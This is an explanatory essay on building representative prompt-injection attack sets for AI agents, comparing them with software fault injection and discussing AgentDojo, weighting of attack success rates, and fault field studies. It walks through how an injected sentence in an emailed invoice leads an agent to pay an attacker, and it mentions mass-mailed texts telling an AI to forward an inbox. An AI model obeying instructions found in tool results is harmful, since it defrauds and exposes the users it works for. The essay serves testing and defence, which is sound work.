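# Making adversarial attack sets for AI agents representative of real-world attacks

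## AI agents, prompt injection and deliberately injected faults

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment system, to carry out a user's task in several steps. Agents act on what they read, so an attacker who can get text to an agent may be able to influence what it does. Developers test for this by attacking their own agents with prepared collections of hostile inputs, called attack sets, and measuring the share of attempts that succeed. Many readers use that share to judge how risky the agent will be in use, which is reliable only to the extent that the prepared attacks resemble real ones. Engineers who build dependable software have worked on a similar problem for decades. In software fault injection, they deliberately put bugs into a working system to learn how it will cope with bugs that nobody has found yet.

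### One injection, step by step

An agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into six steps. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason about what to do next. It then generates a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result, as text, to everything the model has read so far. The loop repeats until the task is finished.

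Prompt injection can occur when a tool's result enters the model's context. An ordinary program can take commands and data through separate interfaces, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as one long sequence. Textual markers separate them, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that no architectural boundary enforces those markers. The model processes the email through the same mechanism as the request.

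Suppose a user asks an agent with access to email and a bank account to summarise an emailed invoice. The sender is an attacker, who has placed a sentence among the line items asking for a payment to an account the attacker controls. The agent calls a tool to open the attachment, and the tool returns the full text of the invoice. The model's context now contains two requests, one for a summary and one for a payment. If the model treats the attacker's sentence as part of the document, it writes the summary, perhaps mentioning the odd request, and the attack fails. If it treats the sentence as an instruction, it generates a call to the payment tool with the attacker's account number, and the software executes the payment. The agent may still write a good summary, in which case the user has no reason to look further.

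In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working, without needing access to the agent itself. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the agent's own input. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, who is trying to get the model to produce prohibited content.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, report that indirect injection is widely considered the top security threat to agents, and they give an example of why it is hard to screen out. A document contains a request to send the completed report to an address given below. If the user has asked for a summary, the request is just content and the agent should not act on it, but if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the request is a legitimate command. An agent can't tell which case applies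 from the request alone, so a test has to include the user's task along with the hostile text.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this pairing. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a state, such as an inbox, a calendar or a list of transactions, which the agent can read and change through tools. The state holds invented, harmless data, with placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as the body of an email or a web page.

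A user task is a request in plain language, and an injection task is an attacker's goal. In the banking suite, one user task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. To run a pair of tasks, the framework writes the attack text into a placeholder and gives the agent the user's request. The agent sees the attack text only when a tool returns the content around it. Each user task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls, which testers can use to place the injection where an agent doing the task will look.

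Within a suite, every user task meets every injection task, and the first version of the benchmark got its size by that multiplication:

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Hofer and colleagues report that the number of pairs had passed 900 by 2026. Researchers still rely on the benchmark. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on all four suites.

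Ordinary code does the scoring. Each user task and each injection task has a check function, which inspects the state after the run: did the email go out, did the money move? Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a second language model as the judge, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. From these checks they compute three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met:

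attack success rate = (number of pairs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) / (number of pairs tried)

The attack success rate means little without the other two measures. An agent that refused to open any file would score zero on it but be useless. A less capable agent can also look safe, because it may follow an injected instruction but fail to complete the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues suspected this was part of the reason that more capable models tended to be easier to attack in the 2024 runs. An attack also counts as successful only if the agent completes every part of the attacker's task. One travel task required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o, the model they studied most closely, often did only one of the two, and the recorded success rate for that task was 0%.

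The models in those runs are long out of date, but the results still show that an attack success rate depends on both the agent and the attack set. The standard attack text, which addressed GPT-4o in general terms, succeeded in 45.8% of cases. When the text called the user by a wrong name, the rate fell to 23.2% with the same agent and tasks. Across the Slack suite, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return, attacks succeeded 92% of the time. Anyone who wants to use such a rate to judge the agent alone therefore needs a reason to trust the attack set.

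### Bugs put in on purpose

*Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) describes software fault injection as a way to anticipate the worst that faulty software can do by deliberately injecting software faults. The field distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error.

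Suppose a billing program should call a function to reset the running total before each new invoice, but a programmer forgot to write the call. The missing call is the fault. It stays dormant, causing no error, as long as the program produces only one invoice per run. On the second invoice, the total starts from the previous customer's sum, and this wrong value in memory is the error. If the program prints it, the customer gets a wrong bill, which is the failure. But a later routine might first recompute the total from the line items and overwrite the wrong value, in which case the error causes no failure.

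Engineers can deliberately inject this fault, a missing function call. *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection* (Natella, 2011) describes how a technique called G-SWFIT does this by editing a program's compiled machine code. The tool finds an instruction that calls a function and removes it if the program doesn't use the function's return value and the call isn't the only statement in its block. These restrictions are meant to make the edit resemble a mistake that programmers really make. Missing calls are common, accounting for 46 of the 668 real bugs in the study behind the technique.

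An injected fault will stay dormant if the system is idle. Fault researchers therefore specify both a workload, the ordinary tasks that the system performs during the test, and a faultload, the set of faults to inject. One component feeds the workload to the system, another injects one or a few faults per run, and a monitor records what happens. The researchers compare this record with that of a fault-free run, called a golden run, to see whether the system tolerated the fault or failed. A series of such runs is called a campaign.

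AgentDojo has nearly the same parts. Its user tasks are the workload, its injection tasks and their wording correspond to the faultload, and the attack-free runs used to measure benign utility serve as golden runs. The vocabulary also carries over, because Avižienis and colleagues classify an attack as a malicious fault from outside the system. Such a fault can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability, which they define as an internal fault that lets an external one cause damage. In the invoice case, the hostile sentence is the external fault, and the vulnerability is that the model does not reliably separate instructions from data. The error is the state in which the agent's next step is to make the payment, and the failure occurs when the agent makes it.

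Testing an agent with an attack set differs somewhat from injecting a fault into code. An engineer who deletes a function call creates an internal defect and then checks whether the rest of the system tolerates it. A tester with an attack set leaves the agent unchanged and supplies only the external input, so the tester has to find out whether the agent has a matching vulnerability. Interface error injection is a closer comparison, because testers corrupt the values that pass between components, for instance by making a software library return an error code to the program that called it. It still differs from an attack in that attackers choose their sentences for their effect, while the corrupted values that occur in real systems are not chosen by anyone for theirs.

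### Why nobody waits for the real thing

Another approach is to watch systems in use and count what goes wrong. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, a 1997 survey by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, notes that this yields data on errors and failures that arose naturally. But failures in well-built systems are infrequent, sometimes years apart, and conditions differ so much from site to site that the statistics are doubtful. Some failures are also too harmful to wait for. Natella recounts the North American blackout of August 2003, in which a bug in an alarm system surfaced under a unique combination of events and helped to cut off power to 50 million people, at a cost of about $6 billion. Similarly, a developer who waits for failures in use may learn of an agent's weakness only after a customer has lost money through it.

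Engineers use the injected faults for two purposes. One is repair: a fault that the recovery code handles badly shows where to mend the code. The other is forecasting, in which they estimate how well the system will handle faults once it is in service. Anyone who reads an attack success rate as a measure of risk is forecasting, and this asks much more of the test. Natella writes the quantity that fault researchers want to estimate as

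c = Σ h(f, a) · p(f, a)

Here f is a fault and a is a sequence of inputs. h(f, a) is 1 if the system handles f correctly under a and 0 otherwise, and p(f, a) is the relative probability that the combination occurs. The sum c is the probability that the system handles a fault correctly, given that one has occurred. It does not include how often faults occur, and Hsueh and colleagues caution that fault injection alone cannot provide measures such as the mean time between failures.

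Experiments can establish h but not p, which depends on conditions outside the laboratory and can change the answer substantially. Natella describes a study by Ng and Chen, who crashed an operating system by injecting faults and estimated how often the crashes corrupted data on disk. With equal weight on every fault type, the estimate was 1.08%. When they weighted the types by their frequency in failure records from IBM's MVS operating system, where synchronisation faults made up 63.5%, it dropped to 0.18%. With weights from a Tandem system, it was 1.25%. The margins of error are wide, from 0.17 to 1.29 percentage points, so the sixfold gap between the first two estimates is only rough, but the software under test was the same for all three.

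AgentDojo's attack success rate is a sum of the same form, with the attacker's success in place of h and, in the first version, every p set to 1/629. Workspace pairs carry 38% of the weight because Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 40 user tasks and six injection tasks for that suite. The weight is not based on the share of real attacks that arrive in office software. This weighting is reasonable for comparing defences, but using the result as a forecast requires further argument. Fault researchers and agent testers both infer how a system will behave in real use from harm they caused on purpose, so both have to show that the harm they chose resembles, in kind and frequency, the harm that will occur in use.

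## What a representative test set is

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) describes "representative" as an overloaded term with no generally accepted definition. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection by AI, distinguishes three uses. In probability sampling, every member of a population has a known chance of selection, so frequencies in the sample mirror those in the population. Other researchers want a sample that contains all the population's relevant subgroups, even if they have to include extra members of the small ones. Epidemiologists may ask only whether a sample can support a particular conclusion. An attack set with ten examples of every known kind of attack would fit the second use, but its frequencies would be wrong if real attackers prefer some kinds to others.

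### Representative of what

A strict definition is the most useful for testing agents. An attack set is representative if it matches a named population of real attacks in the kinds of attack, their entry points, their triggers, and the frequency of each. The population might be all attempts to inject instructions into one company's email assistant during 2026. An entry point might be the body of an email or an entry in the agent's stored memory. A trigger is the condition under which the attack takes effect, such as the user asking the agent to open a certain file.

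*Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) describes representativeness as a mutual property of a sample and a population, so the definition has to name the population that the attack set represents. Representativeness also holds separately for each characteristic, so a set can match the real entry points well but the real kinds of attack badly. *What does it mean to be "representative"?* (2022) also requires a clearly defined target population, and adds that results can generalise to it either in estimate or in interpretation. For example, a test might get an agent's success rate wrong but still correctly show which of two defences is better.

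The population has to include the agent's ordinary work as well as the attacks. Natella applies the requirement to both the faultload and the workload. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows why, using the example of a checker, a component that inspects another program's output and raises an alarm if it looks wrong. The probability that the checker catches an error depends on the faults in the program, the faults in the checker and the inputs that arrive. The same checker attached to a different program will receive different outputs even when the inputs are the same. By the same reasoning, a filter that stops 90% of the bad payments one agent tries to make may stop a much smaller share of another agent's.

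*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally treats the attack success rate in a jailbreak test as an estimate of a quantity in some population. Testers must define that quantity by stating what counts as success, how attackers' goals are distributed, and the conditions attackers work under, including their resources and information. The paper compares the problem to a clinical trial. If the two-year survival rate on a new treatment is higher than the three-year survival rate on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. Researchers often compare attack success rates that likewise measure different quantities.

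Testers may be able to define a population of attacks but not sample it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that if a population's distribution is unknown, no one can demonstrate that a sample represents it. Records of real attacks on agents are incomplete, so a tester will often have to state an assumed distribution and show how much the result depends on it.

### Attacks attempted, attacks that succeed and attacks that are possible

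Suppose that a company's email assistant receives 1,000 injection attempts in a month. Of these, 950 are crude: someone has mass-mailed a text telling any AI that reads it to forward the inbox. The other 50 are tailored, written by someone who knows what the user is working on and can make the request look like part of the job. The crude attacks succeed 2% of the time and the tailored ones 60% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how different the populations can be:

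| Population | Crude | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted (1,000) | 95% | 5% |
| Attacks that succeed (49) | 39% | 61% |
| Attacks that are possible | no frequency | no frequency |

Of every 1,000 attacks on the company, 49 succeed, a rate of 4.9%. To estimate that rate from a test, the tester needs the mix of attacks attempted. But the easiest cases to find are often successful ones, because victims report losses and may never notice an attack that failed. If the tester copies the mix of successful attacks, the test will give a rate of 37.5%, because it will include too many of the attacks that work best. The mix of successful attacks also depends on the agent attacked. If the developer fixes the weakness to crude attacks, every later success will be a tailored one, even though attackers are still sending the same emails.

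The possible attacks are all the texts an attacker could write, in all the places the attacker could put them. They have no frequencies until somebody attempts them, so no sample can be proportional to them. A tester can only divide them into regions and try something in each. AgentDojo does this by pairing every attacker goal with every user task in a suite. Such testing is still useful because attackers may later use attacks that nobody has attempted yet.

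The right population depends on what the tester wants to estimate. In the crash study that Natella describes, Ng and Chen estimated the share of operating-system crashes that damaged files. They discarded any run in which the injected faults had not crashed the machine within ten minutes, and they took their weights from records of failures in the field. These choices are consistent because both concern faults that cause failures. To estimate the share of all bugs that damage files, they would also have needed data on bugs that never crash anything.

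### Coverage, wording, difficulty and prediction

Coverage is the number of distinct kinds of attack in a set, regardless of how often each kind occurs in the real world. People can easily confuse it with representativeness because, according to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), some writers call a sample "representative" when it matches the proportions of a population, and others when it represents groups equally. Coverage and proportionate matching can conflict. Suppose one real attempt in 200 arrives through a calendar invitation. A random sample of 100 attempts may match the frequencies of common attacks well, but it has a 61% chance of containing no calendar invitation. A set with one attack of every kind would include one but misstate nearly every frequency.

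Realistic wording alone does not make a test set representative. A tester could copy injections word for word from attackers' emails and place them in the output of an internal payroll tool that no outsider can write to. The wording would be real, but the set would represent a kind of attack that does not happen.

An attack's difficulty depends on the agent it targets. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 attack texts on an agent and keeps the 100 that work. The success rate of the kept texts against that agent is 100%, although only 1% of the original texts worked. Such a set is useful for comparing new defences, since attacks that always fail don't show which defence is better. But a representative set has to consist mostly of weak attacks if most real attempts are weak.

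Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores agree with what later happens in use. If attackers moved from email to shared documents between January and June, a perfect random sample of January's attacks would still represent January, but its score would be a poor forecast for June. *Predictive Representativity* makes the general point that perfect representativity in one population gives no information about performance in a different one. An unrepresentative test can also predict well by luck, if it includes too many attacks of one kind and too few of another and the errors cancel.

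### How the wrong weights distort a rate

To calculate the effect of a mismatch, divide the attacks into classes. For each class i, let w be its share of real attempts (its field weight), p the probability that an attempt succeeds against the agent, and L the average loss when one does. If attackers make A attempts a month, then

expected loss per month = A · Σ wᵢ · pᵢ · Lᵢ

The sum gives the expected loss per attempt, and multiplying it by the attack rate A gives the expected loss over time. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) similarly presents a method for combining measurements of how a system tolerates faults with the process by which faults occur. The loss formula is simplified in that it treats repeated attempts by one attacker as separate events with the same chance of success.

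An attack test measures p. If the classes have weights v in the test, it reports the sum of v · p, while the success rate in the field is the sum of w · p. The difference is

error = Σ (vᵢ − wᵢ) · pᵢ

Suppose the email company tests its assistant with equal numbers of crude and tailored attacks. The test reports 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.60, which is 31%, while the rate in the field is 4.9%. The error is

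(0.50 − 0.95) × 0.02 + (0.50 − 0.05) × 0.60 = 0.261

or 26.1 percentage points. A test made up entirely of crude attacks would err in the other direction and report 2%, less than half the true rate. More runs would not help in either case, because they would only measure 31% or 2% more precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this as the difference between reliability, which concerns random variation in a measurement, and validity, which concerns whether it measures the right thing.

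The error can't exceed the share of weight in the wrong classes multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest p. Only the differences in p matter because both sets of weights add up to 1, so raising every p by the same amount leaves the error unchanged. In the example, 45% of the weight is in the wrong class and the gap is 58 points, so the limit is 0.45 × 0.58 = 0.261, which equals the error. With two classes, the error always reaches the limit. With more, it is usually smaller. If an agent is about equally vulnerable to every class of attack, the tester hardly needs to know the field weights.

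Even a correct success rate can be a poor guide to losses. If a successful crude attack costs the company $200 and a successful tailored one $5,000, the monthly loss is

1,000 × (0.95 × 0.02 × 200 + 0.05 × 0.60 × 5,000) = $153,800

Tailored attacks make up 5% of the attempts and cause over 97% of the loss. A defence that stopped every crude attack would cut the success rate from 4.9% to 3.0% but save only $3,800. The value of L also depends on whose loss it is. Natella describes a benchmark that ranked the failures of three Windows versions from several viewpoints. The worst failure for availability made the machine unusable, while the worst for feedback to the user lost data without warning.

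A tester who knows the field weights can run a reasonable number of attacks in every class, record the results for each class separately, and apply the weights afterwards. The set itself doesn't have to match the field proportions. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and Cukier and Arlat discuss its use in fault injection in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*. It often makes better use of a limited number of runs, because the tester can give a rare class enough runs to measure its p.

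This correction works only if the test includes every class that matters in the field, because reweighting can't replace a success rate that nobody measured. The attacks within each class must also succeed about as often as the real ones. If attacks in class i succeed with probability qᵢ in the test and pᵢ in the field, reweighting with weights wᵢ leaves an error of Σ wᵢ · (qᵢ − pᵢ). For example, if a tester's "tailored" attacks are clumsier than real ones, the test will underestimate the risk even with perfect weights.

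### The same crashes with three sets of weights

Ng and Chen's crash study is a real example of this method. The researchers injected 13 types of fault into Digital Unix, an operating system for DEC's Alpha workstations, and collected 50 crashes for each type. Seven of the 650 crashes damaged files on disk. Their own computers could not supply field weights, because two machines without injected faults had crashed only twice in the past year. They therefore took the MVS weights, and those for Tandem's NonStop-UX, from published failure records. The table shows how much each type of fault counted in the three estimates:

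| Fault type | Crashes that damaged files (of 50) | Equal weights | MVS weights | Tandem weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bits in program code | 2 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 6.2% |
| Wrong source register | 2 | 7.7% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Deleted branch | 1 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 26.0% |
| Deleted random instruction | 1 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 6.2% |
| Off-by-one error | 1 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 6.2% |
| Synchronisation | 0 | 7.7% | 63.5% | 0% |
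| Seven other types | 0 | 53.8% | 31.2% | 49.2% |
| **Estimated share of crashes that damage files** | | **1.08% ± 0.87** | **0.18% ± 0.17** | **1.25% ± 1.29** |

Much of the difference comes from synchronisation faults, which make up nearly two-thirds of the total under the MVS weights but caused no crashes that damaged a file. Programs that share data use locks to take turns, and the injected fault made a locking procedure return without acquiring or releasing the lock. Most of the resulting crashes were deadlocks, in which parts of the system wait for one another indefinitely.

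The weight on synchronisation faults explains only part of the low MVS estimate. If the researchers had left these faults out and scaled up the other MVS weights, the estimate would have been about 0.5%, still less than half the figure for equal weights. The five types of fault that damaged files carry only 5.5% of the MVS weights, compared with 38% of the equal weights and 51% of the Tandem weights. Synchronisation faults made up 47% of the errors in the MVS records, but their share rose to 63.5% because the researchers could not imitate vague categories such as "undefined state" and chose to spread the weight of those categories over the rest.

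The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and so few crashes damaged anything that the intervals for equal and MVS weights overlap between 0.21% and 0.35%. The Tandem interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate and a sign that the usual approximation works badly with so few events. A single crash after a deleted branch contributes 0.52 percentage points to the Tandem estimate, which would have been about 0.7% if that crash had been harmless. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the weights, and neither MVS nor NonStop-UX was the system under test.

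The researchers also measured how often crashes damaged files held in memory, which most engineers considered much less safe than disk. According to Natella, the rates under the three weightings were 1.54%, 0.60% and 1.46%, each less than half a percentage point above the disk figure. The study could therefore support the claim that memory was nearly as safe as disk on this system under any of the three weightings, but it could not establish how safe either was.

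### Looking for weaknesses

A tester who only wants to find and repair weaknesses doesn't need field weights, because one successful attack shows that a weakness exists. Ng and Chen (1999), in *The Systematic Improvement of Fault Tolerance in the Rio File Cache*, injected faults for this purpose. A file cache holds file data in memory, and a write-through cache also copies every change to disk immediately, which is safe but slow. Ng and Chen wanted a cache that delayed the copying and was just as safe. They crashed the FreeBSD operating system 1,500 times for each design, 100 times for each of 15 types of fault. They aimed for a wide variety of crashes without trying to match their real frequencies.

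The original design lost or damaged data in 39% of the crashes, compared with 3.1% for a write-through cache. Ng and Chen found that in 268 of these 589 crashes, the system hung before it could start the routine that saves data to disk. They added a key combination that starts the routine by hand, and rewrote the routine so that it relied on less of the crashed system. In the next design, 45 crashes caused damage this way. After two more rounds, the share of all crashes that lost or damaged data was 1.9%. In each round they repaired whole categories of weakness, since fixing only the faults they had injected would have improved the score without making the system much safer.

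Even artificial errors can be useful for this purpose. Natella recounts a test of software for a neurosurgical device, which moves a small object through a patient's brain by adjusting the current in a coil. The testers corrupted values at individual lines of the program and found one line where the outcome was acceptable only 48% of the time. The program checked that the current was within safe limits, but then processed the value further and sent it to the hardware without checking it again. The developers moved the check to the end, which fixed the problem without anyone needing to know how often such errors occur. Natella notes that some realism still helps, because developers may otherwise spend time on faults that cannot occur in practice.

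The score from such a search is misleading when read as a forecast. Ng and Chen's 39% gives every type of fault equal weight. With the MVS weights from the earlier study, the same crashes would give about 18% for the original design, 1.5% for the write-through cache and 0.8% for the final design. The designs rank in the same order under either weighting, so the redesign was still a good idea. But anyone using 39% to plan for lost data on a system with MVS-like faults would overestimate the problem by more than a factor of two. Chouldechova and colleagues observe a similar shift in AI testing, where red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, traditionally gave qualitative information and now increasingly produces rates.

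Ng and Chen acknowledged in *The Design and Verification of the Rio File Cache* that their test faults were synthetic and that the system might not tolerate real crashes. They therefore ran a departmental file server on the new cache, and in four years it had more than ten software crashes and lost no user data. This makes a loss rate like the original 39% very unlikely. But ten crashes without a loss are compatible with any rate up to about 26%, which is too few crashes to confirm a rate as low as 1.9%.

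Testers can make the opposite mistake by using a representative set to look for weaknesses. If the email company draws 20 attacks at random from those it receives, it has a 37% chance of seeing none succeed, even though its assistant follows tailored instructions more than half the time. Missing this weakness matters because attackers can change what they send. If they all switched to tailored attacks, the success rate would rise from 4.9% to 60% without any change in the agent. A similar miss might be tolerable with software faults, since a bug does not become more common because a system handles it badly.

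## How fault researchers drew fault types from field records

When programmers fix a bug that has reached users, the fix shows what was wrong with the code. Fault researchers have used records of such fixes to decide which faults to inject and in what proportions. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996), in *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults*, worked from 408 faults found in one release of a large IBM operating system, which Natella identifies as MVS. They injected errors, meaning wrong values in memory, instead of faults, because an injected fault can stay dormant for a long time, while an error can take effect at once. But failing hardware also causes such errors, so they needed a procedure to ensure that theirs imitated software faults.

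### Errors sampled from 408 real faults

The procedure uses four facts about each fault: its type, the error it caused, the component in which programmers fixed it, and its trigger, the condition that exposed it. The types and triggers come from Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), a scheme from IBM that sorts faults into non-overlapping ("orthogonal") classes by the change that corrected them. IBM's researchers designed ODC to give feedback on software development. For instance, a large number of function faults suggests a problem in high-level design. ODC also suits fault injection, because a class defined by a correction gives the tester an idea of what to undo.

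The table shows how many faults of each type caused each kind of error. An address is a value that tells the program where in memory to look. Control errors affect memory subtly or not at all, such as when a program mishandles a user's terminal.

| ODC type | What the fix corrected | Wrong address | Other wrong value | Several wrong values | Control error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A procedure, without a change of design | 26 | 53 | 32 | 43 | 154 |
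| Assignment | A value set wrongly or not at all | 27 | 38 | 6 | 7 | 78 |
| Checking | A missing or wrong test of data or conditions | 13 | 30 | 9 | 10 | 62 |
| Timing | The way parts of a program take turns with a shared resource | 4 | 12 | 6 | 32 | 54 |
| Function | A whole capability, affecting much of the code | 3 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 31 |
| Interface | Communication between parts of the system | 5 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
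| Total | | 78 | 155 | 69 | 106 | 408 |

To build the set of errors, a tester scans the program and lists the fault type and error that could arise at each statement. For example, a statement that sets a pointer could contain an assignment fault that produces a wrong address. The tester then draws entries from the list at random, so that each combination of fault type and error appears in the same proportion as in the field and each component receives its share. During the test, a tool interrupts the program at the chosen statement and writes the wrong value. It does this every time the program reaches that statement, because a bug, unlike a passing hardware glitch, stays in the code.

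The tester has to match the combinations of fault type and error because the two are not independent. Timing faults caused control errors in 32 of 54 cases, but assignment faults did so in only 7 of 78. If a tester matched the totals for fault types and for errors separately, assignment faults with control errors would make up 5.0% of the set, compared with 1.7% of the real faults. Timing faults with control errors would appear less than half as often as they should. An attack set could have the same flaw if it contained the right share of payment fraud attempts and the right share of email attacks, but the wrong share of payment fraud attempts made by email.

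The triggers determine the workload, since an error that depends on unusual conditions needs a test that creates them:

| Trigger | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 284 | 69.6% |
| Recovery or exception handling | 75 | 18.4% |
| Heavy load, near a resource limit | 27 | 6.6% |
| Startup or restart | 14 | 3.4% |
| Unusual hardware or software configuration | 8 | 2.0% |

A test run only under normal conditions would miss the circumstances in which 30% of the faults appeared. It would also distort the mix of errors, because 31% of the faults that produced a wrong address surfaced while the system was recovering from an earlier problem or handling an exception, compared with 12% of those that produced some other single wrong value.

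Christmansson and Chillarege's procedure chooses errors that match a named population in kind, location, trigger and frequency, which is nearly everything a strict definition of representativeness requires. The matching seems to make a difference, since Natella describes an experiment in which errors chosen this way led to a noticeably different mix of failures than generic errors injected at set times did.

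The main difficulty is getting field records, which build up only after years of use and which vendors seldom release. Someone testing a new system has none. Many of the error types were also specific to a mature operating system, and some were too complex for the available tools to inject. Christmansson and Chillarege compared their errors with published ones from Tandem's Guardian90 operating system and found a similar distribution, but they said only that this "adds a flavor of generality" to their data.

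### 668 bugs from open-source programs

Duraes and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, looked for a list of faults that testers could use without such records. Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues report in *Field Studies on Resilience* that, for the 2006 study, researchers read the published corrections for 12 open-source programs, including the Linux kernel, a strategy game and an instant-messaging client. They classified 668 faults discovered after release, 249 of them in the text editor Vim.

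The researchers first gave each fault an ODC type. An automatic tool can't act on an instruction as broad as "inject an algorithm fault", so they also recorded which programming construct was at fault, such as a statement, an expression or a function call, and whether it was missing, wrong or extraneous. Missing constructs accounted for 64.2% of the faults, wrong ones for 33.1% and extraneous ones for 2.7%. In one case, Vim displayed an error message after testing one condition when it should have tested two. The fix added the second condition, so the fault was a missing AND in a branch condition.

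Duraes and Madeira kept a specific fault type if it occurred at least as often as the average type and was not confined to one or two programs. The second rule keeps out the habits of a single team, which matters when one editor supplies 37% of the data. Eighteen types met both conditions, and together they cover 452 faults, or 67.6% of the total. The last column shows which of them G-SWFIT, the injection technique that Duraes and Madeira built on the study, can imitate:

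| Fault type | Faults | Operator in G-SWFIT |
|---|---|---|
| Missing "if" and the statements it controls | 71 | Yes |
| Missing AND in a branch condition | 47 | Yes |
| Missing function call | 46 | Yes |
| Missing "if" around statements that are present | 34 | Yes |
| Missing OR in a branch condition | 32 | Yes |
| Missing small, localised part of an algorithm | 23 | Yes |
| Wrong logical expression in a branch condition | 22 | No |
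| Missing assignment of an expression | 21 | Yes |
| Missing functionality | 21 | No |
| Missing assignment of a value | 20 | Yes |
| Wrong algorithm, needing large modifications | 20 | No |
| Missing "if", its statements and the "else" | 18 | Yes |
| Wrong value assigned | 16 | Yes |
| Missing initialisation of a variable | 15 | Yes |
| Wrong arithmetic expression passed to a function | 14 | Yes |
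| Wrong data type or conversion | 12 | No |
| Wrong variable passed to a function | 11 | Yes |
| Extraneous assignment from another variable | 9 | No |

The 13 types with an operator account for 368 of the 668 faults, or 55%. This may be slightly low because the table uses Natella's counts. Duraes and colleagues list 71 missing function calls instead of 46, and 80 cases of a missing "if" with its statements instead of 71. Their counts add up to the study's total for algorithm faults and also fit Natella's own subtotal for that class. With their counts, the operators match 402 faults, or 60%.

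Matching a fault type is also easier than reproducing every fault of that type, because each operator can act only in certain places. An operator searches for a pattern of machine instructions and makes a specified change wherever the pattern occurs. Suppose a billing program adds a late fee if a payment is overdue. When compiled, this becomes a comparison of two dates, a conditional jump that skips the next few instructions if the payment is on time, and the instructions that add the fee. The operator for a missing "if" and the statements inside it searches for one or more comparisons, each followed by a conditional jump to the same later address, and makes those jumps unconditional. The program then always skips the fee, as if the programmer had forgotten to write that code.

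Three constraints limit the operator to places where such an omission is plausible. The "if" must not be the only statement in its block, and it must control no more than five statements, none of them a loop. It also must not have an "else" part, because the altered jump would then always lead to the "else" statements, which is a different fault with its own operator. Testers can apply the operator without seeing the software's source code, although the patterns have to suit the processor and the compiler.

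### Whether one distribution fits every program

Natella concludes from the field studies that the distribution of ODC types doesn't depend on the system, so testers don't need field data on the system they are testing. This would remove the main obstacle to Christmansson and Chillarege's procedure. The conclusion relies on several premises, some much better supported than others.

One premise is that independent studies agree. In *An Investigation of Java Faults Operators Derived from a Field Data Study*, Basso, Moraes and colleagues collected 574 faults from six Java applications. The table compares these with the 668 faults in C programs and with the IBM faults other than timing faults.

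| ODC type | IBM operating system (354 faults) | C programs (668) | Java programs (574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 43.5% | 40.1% | 47.4% |
| Assignment | 22.0% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Checking | 17.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
| Function | 8.8% | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Interface | 8.2% | 7.3% | 12.9% |

The first two columns are close, even though one describes a proprietary operating system and the other mostly open-source user programs. A chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.06, so chance could plausibly explain the differences. If a tester weighted results for the IBM system by the C shares, 7.5% of the weight would be in the wrong classes.

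The Java column fits less well. Checking faults are well under half as common as in C, function faults are two and a half times as common, and 22% of the weight would be in the wrong classes. Basso and colleagues conclude that programmers' mistakes follow a similar pattern in both languages. That is fair for some of the most common mistakes, since a missing "if" with its statements and a missing function call are among the top three in both studies, but it is hard to defend for the whole distribution. Part of the gap may come from the classification, because a fault counts as a function fault only if correcting it required a design change. Open-source projects keep few records of design decisions, so Duraes and colleagues had to infer this from the code.

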